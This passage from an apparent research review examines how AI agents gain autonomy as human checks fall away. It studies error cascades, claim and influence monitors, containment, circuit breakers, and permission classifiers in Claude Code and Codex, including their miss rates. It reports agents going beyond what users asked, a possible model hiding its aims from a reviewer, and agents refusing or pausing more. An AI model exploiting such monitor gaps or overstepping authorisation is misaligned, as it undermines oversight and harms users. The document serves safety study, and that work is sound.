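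The theory also implies that a step's neighbours affect who does it. In one of the paper's examples, the AI gets the middle of three steps right only 30% of the time, and a person would be quicker at it. The fastest arrangement still has the AI do all three steps in a chain, taking 15.6 units of time instead of 35.4, because giving the middle step to a person would require slow, separate work on the first. In the O\*NET data, a task was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to go to AI when the task immediately before or after it did, comparing within similar occupations or kinds of task. The raw difference was about 11 points, so much of it reflected the type of work. Tasks two places away made no clear difference after these adjustments.

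The order of the work should also matter. Suppose two steps each take 8 minutes by hand, a check takes 6 minutes, and the AI succeeds at each step 70% of the time. If the AI retries until its work passes the check, one step on its own takes an average of 8.6 minutes with AI, so a person does it by hand. When the two steps are adjacent, the AI can do both before a single check, which takes an average of 12.2 minutes, compared with 16 by hand. Workflows that scatter such steps among harder ones should therefore use less AI. Among the business processes, a one-standard-deviation rise in this fragmentation was associated with a fall of 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations in the share of steps that AI carried out. In O\*NET the estimate was too close to zero to show whether the same pattern holds, perhaps because a language model supplied the order of tasks.

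Demirer and colleagues present these results as associations, not causal effects. Neighbouring tasks may suit AI for the same reason, such as drawing on the same documents, even if nobody has chained them together. The usage data show which tasks people gave to Claude but not whether anyone checked the results between tasks, and the analysis counts supervised and unsupervised use alike. It also compares workflows rather than following firms over time, so it can't show whether firms dropped checks after their agents improved.

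### What holds deployed agents back

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence from people who run agents. It draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025. Of those surveyed, 86 had a system in production or on trial. Reliability was the main obstacle. Core technical performance, which covers reliability, robustness and scalability, was the top priority for 38% of practitioners, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. In 68% of deployed systems, agents ran fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene, and in 47%, fewer than five. Among the 31 practitioners who answered a question on evaluation, 74% relied on people to judge the outputs.

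The interviews suggest that teams set these limits deliberately. Sixteen of the 20 gave their agents a fixed workflow to follow. The one team that let its agents explore freely did so in an isolated environment with rigorous automated tests. Other teams had an AI judge score its confidence in each output, sent the doubtful cases to experts, and had people review only a sample of the rest. In these teams, automatic verification replaced some of the human checks, as one would expect if the checks were there because the agents were unreliable.

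The survey respondents came largely from the researchers' own networks and from events about agents, and they answered before the current generation of models was released. They also described what was blocking them, which is weaker evidence of what they would do if those obstacles were removed. Pan and colleagues think that human checks may remain as a deliberate design choice even as agents improve.

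Much of the unreliability in agent pipelines comes from routine software faults. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, analysed 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects. The two most common root causes were mismatched data formats, at 28%, and changes in software the agents depended on, at 22%. Ordinary engineering can fix both, so organisations could remove some human checks even if safety research contributes nothing.

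### How much autonomy people allow

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks what users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it do. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes of uninterrupted work to over 45 minutes. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, so the growth came from a small number of ambitious uses. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled.

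Users also changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience. New users let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to stepping in when something looked wrong, which protects them only while they are watching.

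The evidence that most closely fits the theory comes from Anthropic's own staff. From August to December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The drop may mean that staff gave the agent more autonomy as it became more reliable. But people intervene to correct failures as well as to check for them, so fewer failures would mean fewer interventions even if everyone watched as closely as before.

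Anthropic also examined its public API, through which other companies build on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic says one likely reason is that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. The work that is hardest to judge from its final output would then get the fewest checks per action. However, these figures rely on Claude's classifications, and Anthropic can't see reviews that happen later in a customer's own system.

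Anthropic concludes from its data on Claude Code that models can handle more autonomy than people currently give them. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. If the conclusion is right, a method that reassured users could lengthen unsupervised runs without improving the agent.

### More output, more review

Human checking has recently grown at software companies. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* describes a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard, which covered more than 700 firms from 2021 to March 2026. After firms introduced coding agents, they produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more requests to merge code. But requests took 49% longer to get through, the share for which reviewers asked for changes nearly doubled, and the proportion of staff who reviewed code rose by 14%. AI tools wrote only 23.3%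 of the review comments, although 80% of the firms used them.

In terms of the chaining theory, these firms still check each piece of AI output separately, so more output means more checking. Total human review can rise while individual agents run longer between checks. The backlog also gives firms a stronger reason to cut review when they can. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes de IA* (2026) reports that Chen and Stratton expect much of the bottleneck to shrink if AI code becomes good enough to need less manual review, but that their data don't yet show such an improvement. The article also describes a study of more than 500,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. The study found that the gap between code written and software released widened as the tools became more autonomous.

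### Inside the AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The October rate also varied by type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that serves models.

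The chaining formula gives a rough estimate from these figures, assuming a check takes equally long after either kind of task. Two shorter tasks with separate checks need $2/0.46$, or 4.3, checks on average before both succeed, while one task of twice the length needs $1/0.35$, or 2.9. In March the numbers were 8.7 and 7.7. The case for checking less often became stronger over those seven months, even though most of the longer tasks still failed. But Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which would account for part of the rise. The calculation also ignores the computation that failed attempts use.

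People still steer much of the agents' work. According to OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. Some researchers told the company that agents still produce poor work that needs close review before anyone scales it up.

Agent work can still get less supervision per hour even if no one removes a check. In October, OpenAI's researchers each ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 workdays per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May. A researcher who spent a full eight-hour day only watching those agents would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent work.

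Google has also kept human approval while using AI heavily. AI generated 75% of its new code by April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, and engineers had to approve that code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). At Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Neither figure measures how carefully people review the code before approving it.

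### Is reliability the cause?

Some people clearly give agents more autonomy over time, but reliable orchestration probably explains only part of this. Better models are the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because in the chaining theory a higher success rate has the same effect whether it comes from the model or from the system around it. In Anthropic's data, however, the longest turns lengthened smoothly across model releases, whereas better models alone should have produced a jump with each launch. The company suggests that users came to trust the agent, gave it more ambitious tasks and benefited from improvements to the product. Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in reliability between 2024 and 2026, so some users may have come to trust the agent more, and supervise it less, without much change in its consistency.

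Lower prices probably affect how much work people delegate more than how closely they check it. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed considered running costs negligible compared with the cost of experts such as doctors and senior engineers. At OpenAI, a typical researcher's agent use in October would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September, so cost was hardly limiting their use. Cheap computation does make failed attempts less costly, which favours longer chains with fewer checks.

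Competition could plausibly push firms to drop checks before their agents are ready, since a rival that checks less can charge less or release sooner. None of these studies measures this effect.

Liability gives firms a reason to keep checks. Pan and colleagues found that systems serving outside customers tended to have tighter restrictions, including mandatory human approval at critical steps, because of trust and economic consequences. Teams often deployed agents to their own employees first, where mistakes had less serious consequences. In the three-step example with the weak final check, going from three checks to one saved about 8.6 minutes per job but let errors through in an extra 12% of jobs. The saving disappears if a missed error costs the firm more than about 70 minutes of staff time. A wrongly refused insurance claim could easily cost that much, while a mistaken internal bug report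 might not. Firms therefore have most reason to remove checks where mistakes cost them little, which can include work where someone else bears the loss.

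## How do monitoring, containment and circuit breakers work, and what do they do to performance?

When people check agents' work less often, automatic safeguards have to catch more of the mistakes. The three main kinds watch for different things.

| Safeguard | What it observes | What triggers it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Messages, shared memory, tool calls, run times | A claim or a pattern of activity that looks wrong | Raises an alarm, or blocks the message |
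| Containment | What an agent tries to reach or change | An attempt to go outside set limits | Refuses the action or discards the change |
| Circuit breaker | Failures, or turns without progress | A count or rate above a set limit | Stops, isolates or escalates part of the system |

Monitoring, containment and circuit breakers all take time or money, and all three sometimes stop correct work. They add to capabilities spillover if they also help agents finish more tasks.

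### How one error spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model an error cascade much as an epidemiologist would model a disease. They follow a single false claim through a group of agents that read one another's messages. In each round, an agent that holds the claim has a chance $\beta$ of passing it to each agent that reads its output. It also has a chance $\delta$ of dropping the claim, because it forgets, corrects itself or checks a source. If $s_i(t)$ is the probability that agent $i$ holds the claim in round $t$, then

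$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_{j}\bigl(1-\beta s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where the product runs over the agents whose messages agent $i$ reads. The first term covers an agent that already held the claim and kept it. The second covers an agent that didn't hold it and picked it up from at least one of its sources.

While few agents hold the claim, the equation is nearly linear, and each round multiplies the error by about $1-\delta+\beta\rho(A)$. The matrix $A$ has a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 elsewhere. Its spectral radius $\rho(A)$, the size of its largest eigenvalue, measures how strongly messages circulate in the group. The error therefore grows at first when $\beta\rho(A)$ exceeds $\delta$.

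In a group of five agents that all read one another, each reads four others, so $\rho(A)=4$. For this arrangement the researchers fitted $\beta=0.37$ and $\delta=0.025$, which gives growth of $0.975+0.37\times4$, or about 2.5-fold per round. Growth slows as fewer agents are left without the claim. If each agent starts with a 20% chance of holding the claim, the full equation gives a chance of 41% after one round, 68% after two and 88% after three.

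Better recovery alone could not stop this. Even with perfect recovery, where every agent dropped the claim one round after adopting it, the error would grow 1.48-fold per round at first, because each agent would pass it to more than one other before dropping it. It would level off at about 23% of the group. Designers would also have to cut adoption or links. With perfect recovery, getting $\beta$ below 0.25 or letting each agent read only two others would be enough. At the fitted recovery rate, $\beta$ would have to fall below about 0.006, or designers would have to cut enough links to remove every loop through which a claim could return to an agent that had sent it.

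A one-way chain has no loops, so its spectral radius is 0 and it can never meet the growth condition, but errors still travel down it.

| Arrangement of five agents | $\rho(A)$ | Fitted $\beta$ | Fitted $\delta$ | Predicted early growth per round | Share of agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All read one another | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 2.5-fold | 98% |
| One hub and four workers | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 2.3-fold | 100% |
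| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | none | 92% |

The spectral radius measures growth that comes from claims circulating among agents. In a chain, a false claim doesn't multiply, but each agent is likely to pass it to the next, and that is enough to corrupt the final product. The faulty description of the cancellation button passed from agent to agent this way. The growth condition is therefore a poor guide to the risk in assembly-line pipelines.

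The fitted values also need some care because they come from tests of whether agents repeated a meaningless codeword, which is not the same as relying on a false claim. The researchers planted the codeword in 20 trials per arrangement and counted an agent as infected if it repeated the word. Fits to records of planted false instructions gave similar adoption rates (0.36 and 0.27) for two frameworks in which all agents share a conversation, but matched the data less closely. Xie and colleagues call the condition a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

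They also tested six popular frameworks by giving one agent a plausible but outdated notice about a data source. In five of the six, the notice ended up in every agent's work, even though the teams included reviewers. In LangGraph, a framework with a supervising agent, an error that began with the supervisor reached every agent, while one that began with a worker reached 9.7% of the system. A correction at the second step came after one round of contaminated work, and a correction at the sixth came after almost four. When checking is limited, it is therefore best to focus on the orchestrator and check early in the run.

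### Monitoring what agents tell one another

Xie and colleagues built a monitor that lowers $\beta$ without changing the links between agents, because agents need the information those links carry. The monitor sits between the agents, splits each outgoing message into single claims, and compares them with a record of claims already confirmed. It passes claims that follow from the record. If a claim contradicts the record, the monitor holds the message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence.

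Many claims are neither confirmed nor contradicted. The mode that uses the fewest resources passes these on with a warning label, the middle mode verifies only those from influential agents, and the strict mode verifies them all. After a set number of failed rewrites, the monitor drops the refuted claims and releases the rest of the message so that work can continue.

The researchers tested the monitor on three frameworks and three kinds of task (data analysis, mathematics and factual questions), planting one false message in every run. They compared it with self-review by each agent and with two existing safeguards. One, AGrail, judges whole messages, and the other, a control-flow guard, restricts which agent may act next.

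| Safeguard | Final result free of the error | Free of the error and usable | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Claim monitor, cheapest mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Claim monitor, middle mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Claim monitor, strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
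| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

The monitor's headline result, protection in at least 89% of runs, is an average for its lightest mode, the one that uses the fewest tokens. That mode protected only 58% of runs in the worst combination of framework and attack. In a separate test with no safeguard, about 2% of runs stayed clean, and a run used about 7,400 tokens and took 41 seconds. Compared with that test, the lightest mode uses roughly three times as many tokens and takes more than three times as long, though the two tests are not strictly comparable. Strict mode uses nearly three times as many tokens as the lightest mode and protects only another 5% of runs.

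AGrail and the control-flow guard kept the error out of more than three quarters of the results, but mostly by leaving the team without a usable result. A safety score alone may not show this, so a fair test of any safeguard must also measure completed work.

Detection without blocking also achieved little. When the researchers switched off only the monitor's blocking, it protected 3% of runs and used about 35,000 tokens per run.

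Fitting the cascade equation to the protected runs suggests that in AutoGen, whose agents share one conversation, the cheapest mode slowed the error without stopping it. It cut $\beta$ from 0.26 to 0.05, and the share of agents holding the claim at the end fell from 76% to 17%. But $\beta\rho(A)$ still exceeded $\delta$ by 0.15, so the error was growing by about 15% per round instead of 68%, and the runs ended before it spread far. At that rate an error doubles every five rounds, so a monitor that protects a short run might not protect a long one. The fits are rough, but this possibility matters because more reliable orchestration makes longer runs more attractive.

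This monitor clearly raises task success under attack. Its effect on ordinary work is unknown, because every run in the test contained a planted error. It could help by catching accidental errors, which do the same damage as planted ones, or it could hurt by delaying sound claims that conflict with its record.

### Monitoring patterns of influence

Checking claims one by one is slow. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor that instead looks at how strongly agents affect one another. The monitor records messages, shared memory, tool calls and runtime data such as delays and errors. For each pair of agents, it estimates how much the first agent's activity helps predict what the second does next, compared with using the second agent's history alone.

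These estimates form a matrix, and the monitor tracks its two largest singular values, which measure the strength of the two main patterns of influence. In normal teamwork, the first value stays much larger than the second, even when the agents are busy. In a cascade, total influence rises and the gap between the two values narrows. The monitor starts watching for a cascade when both happen together. It declares one if the pattern of influence also shifts abruptly or spreads across several channels, and the error has a strong enough route through the team. It declares a slower cascade only after it has persisted for several turns.

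The researchers tested the detector on 2,908 runs across four frameworks. With the threshold set so that 5% of harmless runs triggered a false alarm, it caught 79% of attacks on average. On AutoGen it caught 87%, compared with 41% for a language model that judged one turn at a time and 71% for one that read the whole record afterwards. The live alarm, which uses a different rule from this threshold, went off within five turns of the attack in 74% of cases.

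The monitor makes no extra calls to a language model and adds 0.1 to 0.3 seconds per turn, less than 1% of the running time. But it needs access to everything the agents do. When it could see only their messages, it caught 61% of attacks.

False alarms could be the larger burden. Suppose a company runs 10,000 jobs and ten of them are attacked. At the tested threshold, the monitor would catch about eight attacks and raise about 500 false alarms. If every alarm stopped a job until a person reviewed it, the company would investigate more than 60 harmless jobs for each real attack it caught. A stricter threshold would raise fewer false alarms but miss more attacks.

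Venkatesh and colleagues measured detection, not task success. Detecting a fault doesn't help complete the task unless something then repairs it. The monitor also identifies the agent where the trouble began, and did so correctly for 73% to 86% of successful cascades, depending on the framework and benchmark. This could help with repair as well as defence.

### Containment

Containment limits the damage from an error whether or not anyone has noticed it. In the cascade equation, it corresponds to removing links, which lowers $\rho(A)$. It can also limit what agents do to files, databases and other systems.

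The software platform that Shaikh and colleagues studied limits its agents to seven tools and doesn't let them run arbitrary commands. A separate layer on top of the shared project holds the agents' changes, and the platform refuses to merge those changes if any fall outside a declared set of files. If an agent crashes, its unfinished edits never reach the project. This also helps performance, because the platform can retry the failed job without cleaning up first.

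The protection covers only some of what agents do. Installing packages, writing to a service's database, running scripts after a file is saved and calling a model provider all have effects outside the protected layer. The event log whose leftover entries made a correct component fail its test was also outside it. The team found 35 such logs on disk, the oldest four days old. Some actions can't be reversed. *Agent System Operations* (2026) describes a system that inspected agents at checkpoints and repaired the faults it found, and attributes the remaining failures to harmful actions that were already irreversible by the next checkpoint. Preventing such actions requires a limit that applies before they happen.

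How much containment hurts performance depends on whether the limits are in the right place. In one incident on Shaikh and colleagues' platform, a rule confined a repairing agent to the files that an earlier diagnosis had identified as faulty. The diagnosis was wrong, and the agent could not read the file that contained the fault. It spent 107 turns without getting a change accepted, and the component was lost. The team then changed the rule so that the limit would widen when there were signs that the diagnosis was wrong. In one later run, the platform added five files to the permitted set under the new rule, including the one that had caused the loss of a component the day before.

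In that case, weaker containment improved performance. The team never ran the platform with its protected layer switched off, so we can't tell from its records whether containment raises or lowers task success overall. Containment probably helps by making retries safe and hurts by occasionally blocking an agent from a file it needs.

### Circuit breakers

Software engineers borrowed the circuit breaker from electrical wiring. It sits between a program and a service that the program calls, and has three states. While it is closed, calls go through and the breaker counts failures. If there are too many, say five within a minute, it opens, and every call fails at once without reaching the service. This gives the service time to recover and stops the caller from wasting effort. After a set delay the breaker becomes half-open and lets a few trial calls through. If they succeed it closes again,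 and if they fail it reopens. (AI researchers also use the name "circuit breakers" for an unrelated training method, which alters a model's internal representations so that it stops producing harmful output.)

Counting failures adds almost no delay, so nearly all of a breaker's harm to performance comes from stopping the wrong things. A failed call in ordinary software is usually easy to recognise, but agents often fail without producing any errors, as in the loop of fifty-four successful tool calls. Shaikh and colleagues reported that after that incident the platform used breakers that detect a lack of progress. One trips after four identical tool calls, and another after four turns in which the agent gets no new information and changes nothing.

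Progress was also hard to measure. One breaker compared the problems reported after each round of repair and stopped the agent if they hadn't changed. For one class of failure, however, it compared only the name of the failing check, which stayed the same whether the agent had fixed four defects or none, so it was bound to stop every such repair in the third round. In one run, the number of completed components fell from six out of six to three. The breaker ended work on the leading component just as it was about to succeed. Its tests had gone from crashing at the start to five failures and then to two, both caused by one missing entry in a data structure.

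The study records twelve incidents in which the platform's checks blocked correct work, including the breaker's false stop. In another, a check rejected a coding pattern sixteen times across four services, although the framework's documentation recommends that pattern. In a third, the agents spent about an hour on six attempts to fix a login problem that did not exist, because the check recognised only one way of logging in. All twelve ended with a failed component or an exhausted repair budget. A check that wrongly accepts something can be worse. In one case the platform accepted an agent's correct diagnosis but linked it to the wrong file, which left no way to repair the fault.

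False stops compound like errors. If a safeguard wrongly halts correct work once in every thousand steps, a ten-step job will almost always finish without interruption, but a thousand-step job will do so only 37% of the time. A company that wants long unsupervised runs therefore needs very precise safeguards, and research that makes circuit breakers more precise also makes longer runs practical.

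The platform's later history supports this. The team changed the breaker to ignore evidence that could never change, and gave a stalled agent one more round with a stronger model before stopping it. In a run of almost five hours, the breaker reported a stall 23 times without ending work on any component that was still improving. The run finished with all 21 required checks passed. At each startup, the platform now also tests thirteen of its checks on work known to be correct, which takes about 36 milliseconds. If any check rejects that work, the platform does not start.

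Removing checks also helped sometimes. For components too large to divide, the platform has a mode that skips several stages of testing and verification. Runs in this mode were the first to produce an application that worked in a live browser preview. However, they also exposed defects that the skipped stages had been masking, and the team chose which projects used the mode rather than assigning it at random. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the checks reduced the agents' performance.

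Circuit breakers based on simple counts are appealing because they need no judgement about progress. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, describes one that halts a system when it makes too many retries and escalations for its number of stages. Banu supports this with a study by Hao and colleagues in which failed runs on planning tasks averaged 9.4 routing decisions and successful ones 7.3. Because these averages are so close, a limit strict enough to catch most failures would probably also stop many runs that would have succeeded.

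### Tracing which agent caused a failure

After a safeguard stops a run, someone has to find out what went wrong. Researchers call this failure attribution, and usually look for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) sorts the tools into four kinds: those that compare which agents were active in failed and successful runs, those that ask a language model to read the log, those that train a model specifically to trace errors, and those that change a suspected step to see whether the failure goes away.

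An auditor could use a tracing tool to investigate an accident, and a developer could use the same tool to get more tasks finished. Tracing has the clearest measurements of spillover of any method in this area.

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model on more than 2,000 failed runs to identify which agent and step caused a failure. Some of these runs were made by planting a fault in a successful run, so that the source of the failure was known. On a set of hand-built agent teams, and without seeing the right answer to the task, the model named the responsible agent 64% of the time but the exact step only 21% of the time. Feeding its explanations back to existing multi-agent systems over three rounds still raised their performance by 4.8% to 14.2%. General criticism from a larger model, GPT-4.1, helped less, and on one benchmark it made a system up to 5.5% worse.

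Finding the exact step that caused a failure remains hard. *AgentSoV* (October 2026) reports 37.5% and 39.3% accuracy on two sets of failures. This is partly because a failure may have no single cause. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, re-examined 29 cases from a standard benchmark and found the official label doubtful in 14. In one, the orchestrator and a web-browsing agent were both at fault, because the orchestrator told the agent to click a button that did not exist and the agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. GPT-5 found the labelled step in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the doubtful ones.

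Ma and colleagues therefore judge a diagnosis by whether it leads to a repair. Their tool edits the suspected instruction or plan, keeps the earlier steps, and reruns the system from that point. This fixed 18% of failed attempts on one set of general-assistant tasks, 28% on another, and 49% on a set of mathematics problems.

A second attempt can also succeed by luck, so a gain after tracing doesn't prove that the diagnosis helped. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Repair or Resample?* by comparing several ways of repairing the same 536 failed runs from three frameworks, using web tasks and a single model.

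| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Start again with no guidance | 3 | 6.9% |
| Start again after self-review | 3 | 4.3% |
| Start again with a critic's advice | 3 | 3.7% |
| Intervene at a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| Intervene at a suspicious step, with guidance on the fault | 1 | 20.2% |

One targeted repair fixed almost three times as many failures as three fresh starts. The random interventions show that restarting partway through was not enough by itself. The method combined choosing the right step with giving guidance, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

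The systems in this test initially completed about 54 of 600 tasks, and the targeted method repaired 108 of the failures. If it didn't disrupt the successful runs, it would triple the number of completed tasks without a better model. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because the researchers applied the method only to runs they already knew had failed, whereas a deployed version would sometimes interrupt a run that was going well.

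The same study gives reason to distrust smaller gains elsewhere. When Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, more than half of the new attempts failed. One fresh start counted as a repair because it guessed the accepted answer to a question about snowfall in Chicago from general weather patterns, although the data it needed was still missing. Chance may explain some of the improvement that Zhang and colleagues found, but not all of it, since the rival methods had the same number of rounds.

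Tracing also adds less when the task is easy to redo or the agent has already detected a problem. In *CausalFlow* (2026), many failures depended on one or a few steps, but on short mathematics and coding problems a general rewrite sometimes reached higher final accuracy than a targeted repair. In *Agent System Operations*, the tracer identified the exact faulty step in all 72 faulty runs. Adding it to a system that already had monitoring and recovery repaired only two more cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and shortened runs by 1.24 steps on average.

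Developers can also use tracing, a diagnostic tool, to make their next model more capable. *CausalFlow* proposes turning each failed run and its minimal correction into training data, and Zhang and colleagues list better training data among the reasons to build a tracer. None of these repair rates would capture any resulting gain in the next model's capability.

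## Do safeguards lower total risk if they also let agents run with less supervision?

A precise safeguard makes each run safer, but it also encourages people to start more runs and leave them unsupervised for longer. Claude Code is the best-documented case. Anthropic replaced most human approvals with automatic ones in two steps, and it has published figures on both harm and use.

Claude Code originally asked for permission before it changed a file or ran most commands. Users who saw dozens of these requests tended to stop reading them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the first step toward fixing this, a sandbox that lets the agent work freely in chosen folders and connect only to approved servers. The operating system enforces both limits. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox removed 84% of permission requests.

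In March 2026 Anthropic added auto mode, which hands most of the remaining approvals to a classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that harmless actions, such as reading a file, skip the classifier. For riskier actions, a fast first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever was flagged. The classifier must check whether the user authorised the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help. If a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", the classifier should stop it from deleting branches on the shared server, because the user may have meant only the local copies.

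Auto mode also checks work that passes between agents. A subagent treats the orchestrator's instructions as if they came from the user, so a dangerous assignment would look fully authorised to the subagent. The classifier therefore examines each assignment before it reaches the subagent and can block it. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything the subagent did, but can then only attach a warning to the results. These checks look for danger, so they would presumably let the faulty cancellation button through.

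When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. Control returns to a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. At that rate, false blocks would stop about 98% of thousand-action runs if each one ended the run. Because the agent can continue, false blocks alone would take an average of 5,000 actions to reach the limit of twenty.

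Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026. By mid-November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), although some configurations still started with manual approval.

### Is the classifier better than a person?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the research vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, whatever the tester answered. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but about 5% after answering 50 or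 more requests.

The testers caught only six dangerous commands that the classifier missed, so requiring their approval as well as the classifier's would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Fatigue explains only part of their poor performance, since they missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start.

Careful reviewers may do much better than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and so had little to lose. Real users also seem to pay more attention to requests that need it. They reject only 3% of requests for single actions but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, although a plan also contains more to disagree with. Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

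The classifier did worse in the March tests, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than the user wanted. That is about nine cases, and with a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. After a two-week exercise with Apollo Research, a British safety company, the classifier's miss rate on a set of synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

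Anthropic examined real user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such analysis. A model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and assessed how clearly the user had asked for the action. Harm that nobody had explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database appeared in 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of the manually approved ones.

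These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they are not accident rates for ordinary use. If the safety systems flagged a different share of sessions in each mode, the true gap could be larger or smaller. Users also chose their mode, and some chose manual approval because the work was dangerous. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the software company Gusto says he leaves auto mode whenever he works on production infrastructure. Sessions like his would make manual approval look worse than it is. But auto-mode sessions may involve more work, in which case auto mode's benefit per action would be larger than these figures suggest.

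Outside tests matter because Anthropic sells Claude Code, and their results are less favourable than Anthropic's own. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 682 software tasks in which the obvious way of doing the job causes harm. With auto mode, 14.8% of tasks ended in harm, against 19.7% with no approval at all. The agent and the classifier both ran on other companies' models, so the experiment tested auto mode's design without Anthropic's models. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a miss rate of 81% on requests written to be ambiguous about how far the agent should go. They attribute this to a workload fundamentally different from Anthropic's.

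In an independent commentary, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that a classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But Willison notes that the classifier let through 11% of dangerous commands, wants more confirmation from outside Anthropic, and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do damage.

### What people do with the freed attention

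Companies that adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes, by Anthropic's count. Because this compares different users, the gap may partly reflect productive teams adopting it sooner. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. One engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, typically runs three or four sessions in parallel. He once started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and left three code changes for him to review. He says only auto mode makes such work possible.

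In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, agents performed worse under auto mode, safely completing 44% of tasks compared with 57% without any approval system, partly because they refused or paused more often. The two setups also used different software around the agent, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference. The gain in output that Anthropic reports probably comes from saving people's time, since the classifier doesn't make the agent more skilful.

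OpenAI has taken a similar route with its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that reviews any action outside Codex's sandbox. In the paper's illustration, 720 of 10,000 actions would previously have interrupted the user. The reviewing agent approves 713 of them and refuses seven, and the main agent finds another way in four of those seven cases, so a person has to step in only three times. Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often than before. The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the main agent went too far, but the researchers warn that it doesn't guarantee security or protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims.

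Both companies say they now trust agents with longer or more consequential work. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that a year earlier the company would have dismissed the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine. The company says that failures have become less likely but that the damage one could do keeps growing.

### The break-even point

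Total harm depends on three quantities:

$$\text{total harm} = \text{sessions} \times \text{harmful incidents per session} \times \text{average severity}$$

A safeguard that lowers the rate of harm per session can still raise total harm if the number of sessions or the severity of harm grows enough. If the figures from flagged sessions applied to all use, and severity stayed the same, the number of sessions would have to grow by a factor of 6.3/2.4, or about 2.6, to cancel the gain. If sessions grew by 25%, in line with the extra code changes, total harm would still fall by about half.

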